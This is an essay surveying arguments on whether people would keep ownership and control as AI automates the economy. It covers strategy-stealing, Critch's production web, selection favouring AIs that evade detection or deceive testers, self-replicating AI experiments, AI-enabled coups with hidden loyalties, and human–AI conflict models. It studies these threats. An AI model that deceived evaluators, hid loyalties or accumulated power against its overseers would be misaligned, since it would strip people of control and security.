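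In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives this idea a more general form. He supposes that people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an AI system with other aims controls 1 percent. If people split into 99 groups with 1 percent each, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AI system does, then each should end up with as much as the AI system, and people would together keep their 99 percent.

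To keep their share constant, people would have to copy the AI system's spending as well as its portfolio. If they matched its returns but still consumed 3 percent a year, their share would fall along the same path as before. The falling share would overstate their loss, because what people consumed along the way would also be a use of resources for human ends. But even perfectly loyal AI could not keep the human share constant if owners consumed some of their wealth as it grew and their rivals consumed nothing.

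### Frozen fortunes or runaway ones?

Much of the recent argument about ownership after AI concerns which people would own the capital. Rudolf Laine's essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* starts from the observation that talent is hard to buy. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, began two years before SpaceX and had far more money for most of its history, but SpaceX became far more successful. The best people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to sell their services. An AI system with the same talent could be copied for anyone who could pay for the computers. Results would then be easier to buy than ever, and people who had only their talent would lose their usual way of getting ahead.

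Laine later added that many readers thought this was mainly about inequality between people. Laine had meant to raise a worry about humanity's collective position, since a society that no longer needs human labour has less reason to care about humans.

Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, in Astral Codex Ten, restates the inequality argument. If AI does all the work, nobody can get rich by working or founding a company. If everyone also has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return, and today's distribution of wealth is permanently frozen. But that follows only if everyone also spends the same fraction of their wealth. If some people spend a smaller fraction than others, their share of the wealth grows, just as an AI-run fund's share would grow if it spent a smaller fraction than people do.

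Trammell and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next. They think he was wrong about the past because machines needed workers. When rich people bought more machines, each machine earned less and each worker earned more, which limited the concentration of wealth. Once machines can do all the work, extra machines stay useful, so this limit disappears and those who save most keep getting richer relative to everyone else.

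On one account, nearly everything would end up with the people who start out richest, are most patient, take the risks that maximise the long-run growth of their wealth, and are best able to bind themselves and their heirs to this behaviour. Ownership is already very uneven. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. New AI companies are even harder for small savers to buy into while they remain private. Closely held firms now account for 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

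Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commented under the essay that the eventual owners would more likely be AI systems than the heirs of today's rich. Except for starting wealth, an AI-run fund would meet the conditions on Trammell and Patel's list better than any family. It need not spend its wealth on consumption or divide it among children, and Trammell and Patel mention that AI agents may be much easier to commit to a policy than people are. They reach a different conclusion because they treat AI entrepreneurs as capital that people own and pass on. If every AI system has a human owner, people compete only with one another, and their combined share of wealth stays at 100 percent, however unequally it is divided. But Beren and Kulveit expect some AI systems to accumulate wealth for themselves.

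In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes an earlier step in the argument. He accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way, perhaps to 70 percent, but argues that it could approach 100 percent only if human work became worthless in every use or the return on capital stayed forever above the level at which people would rather consume than invest. Limits on land or energy could bring returns down. Fast progress also makes equipment obsolete sooner, so investors need a higher return to replace it. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI already lose 30 percent of their value a year.

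If Albrecht is right, people would still have wages to save, and even a small wage could protect much of their ownership. Suppose an economy has capital of 300 and output of 100, and people earn 5 in wages. They consume 3 percent of their wealth as before and save the rest of their income. As their share of the capital falls, their wages grow relative to what they own, and the decline stops when they own about 56 percent. But wage earners with few assets usually spend most of what they earn. If people spent all their wages on top of the 3 percent, the wages would not slow the decline in their share.

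People could also save more in anticipation. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect wealth to determine how much AI labour they control later. Each saves more to get ahead of the others, but because all do it, none gets ahead and all give up consumption. Saving more would still help people relative to non-human owners. If every household cut its consumption from 3 to 2 percent of wealth, none would gain on another, but all would fall behind the fund more slowly.

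### Taxes that people spend and taxes they invest

A tax can give people an income from wealth they do not own. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood work out how high such a tax should be in an extreme hypothetical case. A single AI entity owns all the capital, spends part of it on its own aims and reinvests the rest. People own nothing and live entirely on a tax on the entity's capital. If they tax too much now, less capital will be left to grow, and they will have less to tax later.

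Under a standard assumption about how people value extra consumption, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which they discount the future, about 4 percent. This rate doesn't depend on how productive the machines are or what the AI entity wants. Capital that would grow by 20 percent a year without the tax still grows by about 15 percent with it. If people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time, they consume more early on, and the best rate in the same example is about 11 percent.

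Korinek and Lockwood suggest several ways an economy could come to resemble their model. In one, AI systems seek resources as a means to their own ends. In another, a few people own the whole AI industry but already have all they want, so they reinvest nearly all the profits in it. That economy would need similar taxes to support everyone else, but people would own 100 percent of it.

How a tax on non-human wealth affects human ownership depends on whether people spend or invest the proceeds. Suppose a government sets the tax at a rate *t*. If people spend the proceeds on top of the 3 percent of their wealth they usually consume (*c*), the tax only slows the growth of non-human wealth, and the human share of all wealth (*s*) changes by −(*c* − *t*) × *s* × (1 − *s*). If a public fund invests the proceeds, and people consume 3 percent of everything they own, including the fund, the human share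 changes by (1 − *s*) × (*t* − *c* × *s*). The table shows the results if people begin with half of all wealth.

| Policy | Human share after 50 years | Human share eventually |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 percent | Near zero |
| 2 percent tax, spent | 38 percent | Near zero |
| 2 percent tax, invested | 58 percent | 67 percent |
| 4 percent tax, spent | 62 percent | Near 100 percent |
| 4 percent tax, invested | 81 percent | Near 100 percent |
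| Non-human owners must spend 3 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |

If people invest the money from a tax set below their own rate of consumption, it can halt the decline in their share of the economy, but if they spend it, it can only delay the decline. The difference is greatest for people who own nothing. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, they could live on the tax forever and still own nothing. If they instead invested a 4 percent tax and consumed only 3 percent of what they had accumulated, they would own half the economy in about 22 years, but would have almost nothing to live on at first. In practice, a fund would have to divide the money between living expenses and investment.

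Existing taxes would be poorly suited to this. Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of government revenue while people are still the main consumers, but these taxes collect nothing from an owner that buys nothing for itself. Corporate taxes do apply to non-human legal entities, but companies can currently deduct depreciation and interest. These deductions largely exempt the ordinary return on capital, which is what a non-human owner would reinvest.

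Inheritance tax could even work against human ownership. Trammell and Patel favour it because people care less about their heirs' money than about their own, so a tax on large bequests should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. But foundations and AI-run funds never die, so the tax would fall only on human fortunes. If people then spent the revenue, the human share of wealth would drop faster. The tax would also give rich people another reason to leave their money to a foundation.

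Land taxes avoid this problem because every landowner pays, and nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it in response. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5 percent, which caps what such a tax could raise. In the economy with an output of 100, that is 5 units, the same as the wages in the earlier example. If people invested this revenue, their share would again hold at 56 percent. The cap would rise if machines took up so much land that it became scarce.

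Another remedy is to give everyone shares. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* describes Le Grand's proposal for universal basic capital, an equity stake for every citizen, and Corneo's argument that a public wealth fund could share out the returns on capital without the economic damage of very high income taxes. If the shares come from rich people, the transfer itself does not change the total that people own, but that total may fall faster afterwards because poorer owners tend to spend more of what they have. In the example with the frugal family, only that family kept pace with the fund, so giving its wealth to everyone else would leave nobody keeping pace.

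Equality among people and a high human share can therefore conflict. A public fund could achieve both by owning shares on everyone's behalf and paying out only part of the return. Personal shares that pay dividends but cannot be sold could also achieve both. Trammell and Patel think a limit on how fast people may spend their capital might be necessary anyway, to stop families from using up assets that all their descendants would depend on. They also propose a minimum rate of spending for the rich. Applying that minimum to foundations and AI-run funds would hold the human share steady without any tax, as in the last row of the table, if regulators could tell spending from investment.

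### An owner beyond the tax collector's reach

Many countries have foreign owners, who pose a problem for a national government similar to the one that non-human owners would pose. No country has yet lost ownership of its capital to non-humans. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that imports its AI from a foreign company, which owns the technology and collects a licence fee worth about an eighth of the country's output. If the country doesn't tax the fee, the foreign owner gradually acquires around 70 percent of its capital. If the fee grows with automation to a quarter or half of output, foreign ownership approaches 100 percent.

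In this model, a wealth tax on residents lowers the Gini coefficient of household wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, on a scale where 0 means every household has the same wealth and 1 means one household has it all. The tax does not reach the owner abroad, who can instead be taxed through a levy on the licence fee at its source. The same problem would arise in a machine-only economy, where a tax based on residence could not reach an owner that has no residence. The simulation is less informative about timing because its results depend on assumptions, such as that the economy always produces at full capacity.

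Owners could also move the capital itself. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts in two countries. When one raises its tax, the investor sends all new investment to the other. The lower-tax country then has twice as much of the investor's capital as the higher-tax one after about a decade if returns are 5 percent a year, and after no more than a year if they are 100 percent. Robot factories also would not need to stay near skilled workers. Fast growth makes taxing capital more valuable but harder for any one country to do. Trammell and Patel therefore call for a global tax, though they admit it would be difficult to achieve.

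Two other, more drastic policies would keep the human share at 100 percent by allowing no other owners. In one, the state owns all the capital on behalf of its citizens. Trammell and Patel point out that this would not require central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could still compete with one another using the state's money. The other, proposed by Beren, leaves private property alone but would prevent AI populations from emerging that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. He thinks this might be feasible because companies have little to gain from AI systems that work for themselves. A reader replies that companies will hurry to build agents that can pursue long-term goals, because such agents are worth more to them.

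## Why would an economy built to serve people stop serving them?

Machines might be able to run an economy and buy its output, but someone would first have to set up such an economy. Scott Alexander argues in *Ascended Economy?* that every chain of customers and shareholders should end in a person, which is a reason to doubt that anyone would. Nobody needs a closed loop of steel and mining robots, so no company that depends on human customers would pay to build one. A very rich person could, but Alexander asks why anyone would want to.

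He also considers owners that are not people. A philanthropist might found an automated charity that only supports research in mathematics. If it held 0.1 percent of the money, people would still direct the other 99.9 percent. The charity's share could grow, however, because an owner that spends nothing on itself slowly gains on people who consume part of their wealth. Paying for research would slow or prevent that growth.

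The remaining possibility is that such an economy starts by accident. Alexander mentions two bidding algorithms that together raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. They didn't need a reader to do this, but they also produced nothing. A loop of real companies would have to keep finding ore and electricity, so it would be much harder to start by mistake.

### Small errors in a long chain

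Alexander's other exception, a long chain of slightly misdirected suppliers, could be serious because the losses compound. Suppose every company in the chain from a mine to a family buying a car devotes 99 percent of its effort to what its customer wants and 1 percent to something else. The loss from one layer is trivial, but after a hundred layers only 37 percent of the effort (0.99^100) still serves the family. If each company devotes 90 percent instead, almost none of it does.

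This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors. In a market, a carmaker that receives the wrong steel switches suppliers, and a family that dislikes the car buys a different one. But this correction starts with people who can refuse to buy, so it would weaken as their share of all purchases shrank.

Alexander cites a possible case of drift, a proposal to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London. Traders would use them to exploit the time light takes to cross the ocean. He isn't sure which human need this serves. The money would still come from human investors' savings, though. A wasteful industry like this can grow only as long as someone else pays for it, whereas a machine-only economy would have to fund itself.

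### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes how companies might reach that point without anyone intending it. His story of a "production web" goes roughly as follows.

1. Technology companies develop AI tools that can manage a business. Managers use them to automate most of their own jobs, and companies that do without them fall behind.
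2. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another, since they negotiate faster than companies run by people. Together with robotic manufacturers, they can soon operate without any input from outside.
3. One of these companies develops AI engineers that improve the management software. Within a few years machines replace all the workers at most of the companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.
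4. People can buy a wealth of very cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they used to audit.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Competition law offers no remedy, because it looks for harm to consumers and prices are low.
6. People finally agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, but they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

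In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, the banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more keeps replacing whichever part of the system is slowest. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

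Repairing or shutting down a single company would therefore achieve little. Critch recommends both building AI systems with a strong preference against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure.

Ordinary competition is enough to explain the first three steps, but it less easily explains why the companies stop benefiting people, since a company that produces more can also pay its owners more.

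### Would a loyal company fall behind?

Paul Christiano objected in the comments on Critch's post that a company whose AI chief executive was loyal to the shareholders would also automate everything, trade with the other automated companies and invest as efficiently as they did. It could then give the proceeds to its shareholders. Competition rewards companies for producing, whatever they mean to do with the money. If food or oxygen ran short, a loyal AI system would work as hard to secure them as other systems worked to secure electricity for their factories.

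Critch replied that loyalty comes in degrees and that companies would give some of it up for speed. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but none can stop first without its company falling behind. Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining between companies, much like the layoffs in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

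Christiano disagreed that such a system was nearly loyal. For him, an AI chief executive that keeps the board content for now while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of an AI system with the wrong aims, and so is one that takes people's property and will not return it on request. Another commenter suggested that the two men disagreed about how much work it takes to check an AI system. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, a board that skipped the check would be giving up a little safety for a little speed. If it took a large fraction of the effort needed to train the system, the board never had much control over it.

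Critch also argued, more broadly, that entities whose only plan for their resources is to acquire more tend to outcompete those that want something else, such as for people to have good relationships with their children. Christiano asked why such entities would beat people who want good lives for everyone but invest just as much in the meantime. Critch answered that anyone who wants influence will find it easiest to copy or invest in the organisations that are best at gaining it. Those organisations share a simple aim, so they can strike deals with one another more easily than whole societies can.

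Christiano considered American and Chinese makers of the same product. If an American company gave its know-how to its Chinese rivals, it would lose ground to American companies that sold theirs. Selling know-how would also benefit the United States, so competition gives the producers no special reason to cooperate against their own countries. Critch answered that fast automated companies could still agree to charge each other less whenever both gained, but he did not explain why companies loyal to people could not make the same deals. Critch's argument about speed is stronger, because loyal companies cannot avoid the delay of human checks by copying their rivals.

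Loyalty to shareholders might not be enough to keep an economy serving people. One commenter pointed out that companies try to raise their share price, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor in which they have also invested. An AI system that cared about everything its shareholders wanted would avoid such harms, but one trained only to raise the share price would not.

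Another participant doubted that governments would do nothing. The United States, China and their allies dominate the AI and computing industries, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. Honest and very capable AI advisers would warn their leaders in time, and bargaining should be feasible because few governments would need to agree. This defence could fail if small firms or countries caught up with the great powers before those powers acted. Critch put the chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 percent.

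### Copying the winner's strategy

Christiano's objection is an instance of his strategy-stealing assumption, that people can keep their share of influence by copying whatever works for an AI system with other aims. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a strategy.

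The proof does not apply to the economy because people and machines do not follow the same rules. Discussions of the assumption suggest several ways it could fail.

People's AI systems might be better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as increasing a company's profits, than goals that are hard to measure, such as making a town a good place to grow up. If so, owners who wanted only profit would gain on everyone else, even if every AI system was loyal.

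Obedience can also be a handicap, because an AI system that defers to its owner's judgement repeats the owner's mistakes, and rivals can exploit those mistakes. Christiano answers that owners can leave the strategy to the system, asking it to gain influence they can use later and to ensure that they remain in control of that influence. This works only if owners can tell whether they still have control, which again depends on how much effort checking takes.

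Christiano worries that some people will not try to copy the winning strategy. They may care little about the distant future, or hand what they own to a badly designed AI system because it seemed like a good idea. Their share of resources would then go to others, though not necessarily to machines.

Finally, unlike machines, people need food, clean air and mild temperatures. An AI system could threaten to ruin the air, and people could not make an equal threat in return. Christiano doubts that keeping the planet habitable would become expensive relative to a fast-growing economy. But the threat could still work if the AI system had the power to stop people from preventing the damage.

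### What it costs to serve people

Consider two groups of companies, each with its own machines. The first reinvests all its output, after replacing what wears out, and grows at a continuously compounded rate of 50 percent a year. The second gives a fraction *f* of its output to people. After *t* years the first group is larger by a factor of

e^(0.5 × *f* × *t*).

If the second group gives away 1 percent, it grows at 49.5 percent a year and falls behind by a factor of 1.65 in a century. If it gives away half, it grows at 25 percent a year and falls behind by the same factor in two years. The first group grows by a factor of 1.65 in one year, so giving away 1 percent for a century leaves the second group one year behind.

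No economy on Earth could grow at 50 percent a year for a century, since it would end up about 5 × 10^21 times as large. Land and ore would run short long before a 1 percent gift made much difference. Christiano gives a similar example where everyone else saves 99 percent of their income and he saves 95 percent. He estimates that his share falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, his share falls by only about 31 percent, which strengthens his case.

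What people ask for matters more than whether they ask for anything. The table compares a rival that reinvests everything with groups that start at the same size but meet different human claims.

| What the group provides | Size relative to the rival after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of goods, at first 10 percent of output | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| A fixed amount of goods, at first 68 percent of output | 32 percent | 32 percent |
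| 1 percent of output every year | 95 percent | 86 percent |
| 10 percent of output every year | 61 percent | 22 percent |
| Half of output every year | 8 percent | 0.06 percent |
| Human approval of decisions, which slows growth to 40 percent | 37 percent | 5 percent |

A group that maintains a fixed standard of living for its people falls behind its rival at first, but consumption then shrinks towards zero as a share of output, and the group comes to grow as fast as its rival. Even a group that held consumption at 68 percent of its initial output, close to American consumers' share of GDP now, would remain about a third of its rival's size. Reserving land for people may also reduce output only slightly. In Barnett's formula for an economy where land earns 10 percent of income, setting aside a tenth of the land lowers output by only about 1 percent.

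Competition would put much more pressure on claims that grow with the economy or slow it down. These include a large constant share of output, jobs reserved for people at every company, and required human approval for every decision. If human approval slows growth from 50 to 40 percent, the loss is as large as giving away a fifth of output, and it never shrinks. People could therefore keep their income more easily than their control.

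Critch accepts that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he worries about the early years of rapid growth. The table partly supports this worry, because a fixed amount of consumption takes its largest share of output at the start. If people were only a third of their rival's size, they would lose nothing they already have as long as the rival respected property. But being smaller could be disastrous if the rival could outbid them for land or defeat them in war.

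People might avoid even the early loss by waiting. Christiano refers to an argument about two civilisations that spread through space, one that wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives and one that wants only to expand. The first can expand almost as fast as the second if it postpones the happy lives until no more galaxies are within reach, because its probes would only have to carry a few extra instructions. The plan requires great patience and instructions that survive billions of years of copying. People alive during the transition could also postpone luxuries, but they would still need food.

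### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that selection will act not only on companies and groups of companies but also on the AI systems they use. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever works best.

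Hendrycks compares an AI system that follows the rule "don't break the law" with one that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options and will sometimes earn more. If it starts as 1 percent of all AI systems and companies make 10 percent more copies of it in each generation, it would make up half of them after about 48 generations. That would take less than a year if developers released a new generation every week.

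In general, if a type with an advantage *a* makes up a share *q* of the population, its share changes in each generation by

*a* × *q* × (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + *a* × *q*).

This is nearly the same formula as the one for the human ownership share. A fund that spends less than people do gains wealth just as a type that is copied more grows in number, and neither has to intend it. Hendrycks also uses "selfish" without implying intent, to mean behaviour that spreads an AI system's own traits at others' expense. He expects selfish systems to displace altruistic ones even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

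The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that whether selection produces selfishness depends on who does the selecting. Wild animals evolved to look after themselves, but dog breeders chose animals that were gentle and obedient, and often killed those that bit people. Breeding meets Lewontin's three conditions just as well as evolution in the wild does. An animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to copy and release.

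In the example with two types of AI system, suppose inspectors find and withdraw a fifth of the law-breaking systems in each generation. For every 100 copies of the law-abiding type, companies make 110 of the law-breaking type, but only 88 of those stay in use. The law-breaking type therefore dies out instead of taking over. Any detection rate above about 9 percent is enough to cause this.

Competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the philosophers Boudry and Friederich note that the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode standards. Regulation helped in both industries. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many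 uses and its designers poorly understand how it works. They also accept that breeders can want dangerous traits, as armies might.

Passengers reward safe airlines because their own lives are at stake. A machine-only economy would have no passengers, and its buyers would be companies that wanted cheap steel or fast delivery. The domestication argument is therefore much more reassuring if people still buy most of the output. If they stopped, regulators would have to do nearly all the selecting on their behalf.

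Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. But they think that even then, very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would make the outcome less Darwinian, but would help people only if the systems' plans provided for people.

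In the journal PNAS in 2026, Boudry accepted that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be dangerous but argued that three scientists had overstated how near it was. He made a similar case in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), though he also finds it strange that writers on AI risk have neglected selection, since it is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures.

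Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, breeders can judge them only by how they behave in tests, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The problem is worse if a system deceives its testers. In the example, deception that lowered the detection rate from 20 to 5 percent would let the law-breaking type spread again.

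Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. These show that AI systems can reproduce without human help. The three scientists acknowledge that the experiments do not yet show evolution, which would also require copies to differ, survive and pass on their differences over many generations. But they argue that governments should act before such evidence appears, given what is at stake.

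Regulators would first need to know which AI systems to worry about. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between human-controlled breeding and open ecosystems useful but too vague to enforce. They propose that existing risk assessments also measure the capacity of an AI system and its surroundings to evolve. In the example, a regulator would need to know how much faster companies copy the law-breaking type than the other, and how often inspections catch it.

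## Who would enforce property and keep the peace?

A deed to a robot factory protects its owner only if someone will enforce it. Estimates of how fast people's share of wealth might fall assume that someone will. Today courts decide who owns what, and human police officers and soldiers enforce their decisions. In a machine-only economy, machines would do this work too. Human owners would depend on machines to protect their property, and there might be no higher authority to settle disputes between the most heavily armed owners.

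### Why rulers have needed willing soldiers

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the few can govern the many only through opinion, because the governed always have more force than their rulers. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

Hume meant the opinions that the government is useful, that its rulers have a right to power and that owners have a right to their property. He thought fear and the hope of reward strengthen a ruler's power but could not be its foundation. A tyrant can use his own strength only against the people next to him. Everyone else fears the people who obey him, and those people need some reason to obey.

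In March 1917 soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on demonstrators in Petrograd, the Russian capital. The next morning they refused to shoot again, killed their commander and went to nearby barracks to win over other regiments. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had joined them, and three days later the tsar abdicated. His government still had plenty of rifles in the capital but too few people willing to fire them.

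Such refusals are rare, and armies have often fired on crowds. But a ruler who has to worry about refusals must keep at least a few thousand armed people content, and those people have families and friends in the rest of the population.

### What robot soldiers would change

A ruler could stop needing soldiers' consent long before the last human soldier left the army. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 soldiers and needs 600 to hold the capital. An order to hold it fails if 401 refuse. If robots replace 300 of the soldiers, 401 of the remaining 700 people would have to refuse. Once robots replace 600, the ruler can hold the capital even if every human soldier refuses.

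Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects the most likely to attempt a coup, and they think even established democracies are at risk. Today's dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the government. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons development could replace many of these people. Some of these systems might be openly loyal to one leader. Others might appear to serve the state while hiding a loyalty their developers had built in. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves.

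Someone plotting a coup would still need people to repair the robots and run the power stations until machines could do that work too. Closure would therefore remove the last workers who could stop a coup by going on strike.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) applies similar reasoning to relations between rich and poor. Feudal lords specialised in violence, but they needed peasants to grow their food. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some wealth and power partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. Robots could end both kinds of dependence, and a country's military strength would no longer depend on the size and health of its population. The elite would then have less reason to pay for other people's welfare and more power to take those people's property.

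Carvalho presents this as a worst case, and his evidence from the present is much narrower. He cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which helped suppress it. So machines already make it easier to find protesters, but human police still have to arrest them.

Hume's argument would still apply to robots that could refuse orders, but a person whom the robots obeyed without question would need nobody's good opinion. If developers trained AI soldiers to follow the law rather than whoever was in command, an unlawful order could fail as it did in Petrograd. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that forbid AI systems to help with coups, and audits for hidden loyalties. If the AI soldiers had aims of their own, human rulers would have to win them over as the sultan had to win over his guards.

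A reader of Beren's essay asks why very powerful AI systems would accept the present economic system. Another replies that armies and police forces have the greatest need for AI that can outwit determined opponents, and that their main purpose is to defend the existing order. This is a plausible account of who would build such systems first, but it gives less assurance about whose property the systems would protect once their owners no longer needed everyone else.

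### Rivals with no ruler above them

Several automated powers, which could be states, companies or AI systems, might coexist with no common ruler. Economists model this as a contest in which each power divides its resources between producing things and fighting over what everyone has produced.

Suppose *N* powers each have resources *R*. Each spends *F* on fighting and produces *R* − *F* with the rest. Power *i* then gets this share of everyone's combined output:

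*F(i)^m* ÷ (sum over all powers *j* of *F(j)^m*)

The exponent *m* measures how decisive fighting is. If one of two powers spends twice as much as the other, its share is twice the other's when *m* is 1, four times when *m* is 2, and about 1.4 times when *m* is 0.5.

Each power keeps moving resources into fighting until another unit would gain it nothing. If all the powers spend the same amount, the costs and gains of that extra unit are:

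- Cost: total output falls by 1, and the power would have received 1/*N* of that.
- Gain: its share rises by *m*(*N* − 1) ÷ (*N*² × *F*), and total output is *N* × (*R* − *F*), so it receives *m*(*N* − 1)(*R* − *F*) ÷ (*N* × *F*) more.

Setting the two equal gives the fraction of resources that each power spends on fighting:

*F* ÷ *R* = *m*(*N* − 1) ÷ (1 + *m*(*N* − 1))

Two rivals spend half of what they have on fighting when *m* is 1, while ten rivals spend 82 percent even when *m* is only 0.5. Fighting grows with the number of rivals because each power keeps a smaller share of what it produces. With ten equal rivals, the other nine end up with nine tenths of it.

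The loop of steel and mining robots shows what this could do to growth. In peacetime its stock of robots gains 30 percent a year and loses 10 percent to wear. The table assumes that robots that fight do no mining but wear out at the usual rate, and that the fighting destroys nothing.

| Number of equal rivals | Share fighting, *m* = 0.5 | Yearly growth | Share fighting, *m* = 1 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
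| 1 | None | 20 percent | None | 20 percent |
| 2 | 33 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent | 5 percent |
| 3 | 50 percent | 5 percent | 67 percent | None |
| 5 | 67 percent | None | 80 percent | −4 percent |
| 10 | 82 percent | −4.5 percent | 90 percent | −7 percent |

An economy that achieved closure could therefore still run down because its owners did not trust one another. But these figures are much too pessimistic as a forecast. Most countries today spend only a few percent of GDP on their armed forces, even though no world government protects them. In the model, rivals can seize everything that anyone produces, and there are no alliances, treaties or fear of later retaliation to restrain them. The model also leaves out the destruction caused by fighting, which would make the outcome worse.

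The model can also describe powers with unequal weapons. Suppose people and a group of AI systems each have resources of 100, *m* is 1, and people get only a hundredth as much fighting strength from each unit they spend as the AI systems do. In equilibrium, people spend 91 of their 100 on defence and the AI systems spend 9. Total output is 100, of which people keep 9. Their weak defences use up nearly all the resources they could have put into production, but without them the formula would leave people with nothing, however little the AI systems spent.

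### When one power wins

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Jack Hirshleifer asks when such a contest can continue indefinitely. He uses "anarchy" to mean a system in which nobody regulates the seizing and defending of resources, which he considers a kind of order rather than chaos. Anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a formless state that he calls "amorphy", or to something more organised, such as a hierarchy.

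An example shows why diminishing returns matter. Two powers hold 60 and 40 percent of a territory and always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting. Each year they divide the territory again by the formula above. If *m* is 0.5, the split becomes 55 to 45 and then about 53 to 47, so the weaker power catches up. If *m* is 2, the split becomes 69 to 31, then 84 to 16, then 96 to 4, and the stronger power soon rules the whole territory.

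The survival condition matters for machines as well as for people, because worn-out robots have to be replaced. In the table, five rivals can barely keep up with replacement when *m* is 0.5, and only three can when *m* is 1. If more rivals than that began to fight, some would have to merge, surrender or fail.

AI could make fighting more or less decisive. A cyberattack that disabled all of a rival's robots at once would turn a small lead into a complete victory. But if weapons could survive any first strike and destroy the attacker's factories, even a much stronger power would gain little by attacking.

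A single ruler would end the waste. In the steel loop, growth could return to almost 20 percent. But everyone else would own only what the ruler let them keep, since no rival could punish the ruler for taking their property.

### Could machines make promises they have to keep?

Rivals would gain much by agreeing to fight less. Without an agreement, two powers with resources of 100 each keep only 50 when *m* is 1. If both promised to spend only 10 on fighting, each would keep 90. But if one secretly spent 35, it would get about 121 and leave the other with 34. For the agreement to hold, each power would need to be able to check on the other or make cheating impossible.

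AI systems might have ways to enforce property and keep the peace that people lack. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that AI systems could inspect one another's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves to make inspection easier. Two systems could also build a third one together and trust it to act for both.

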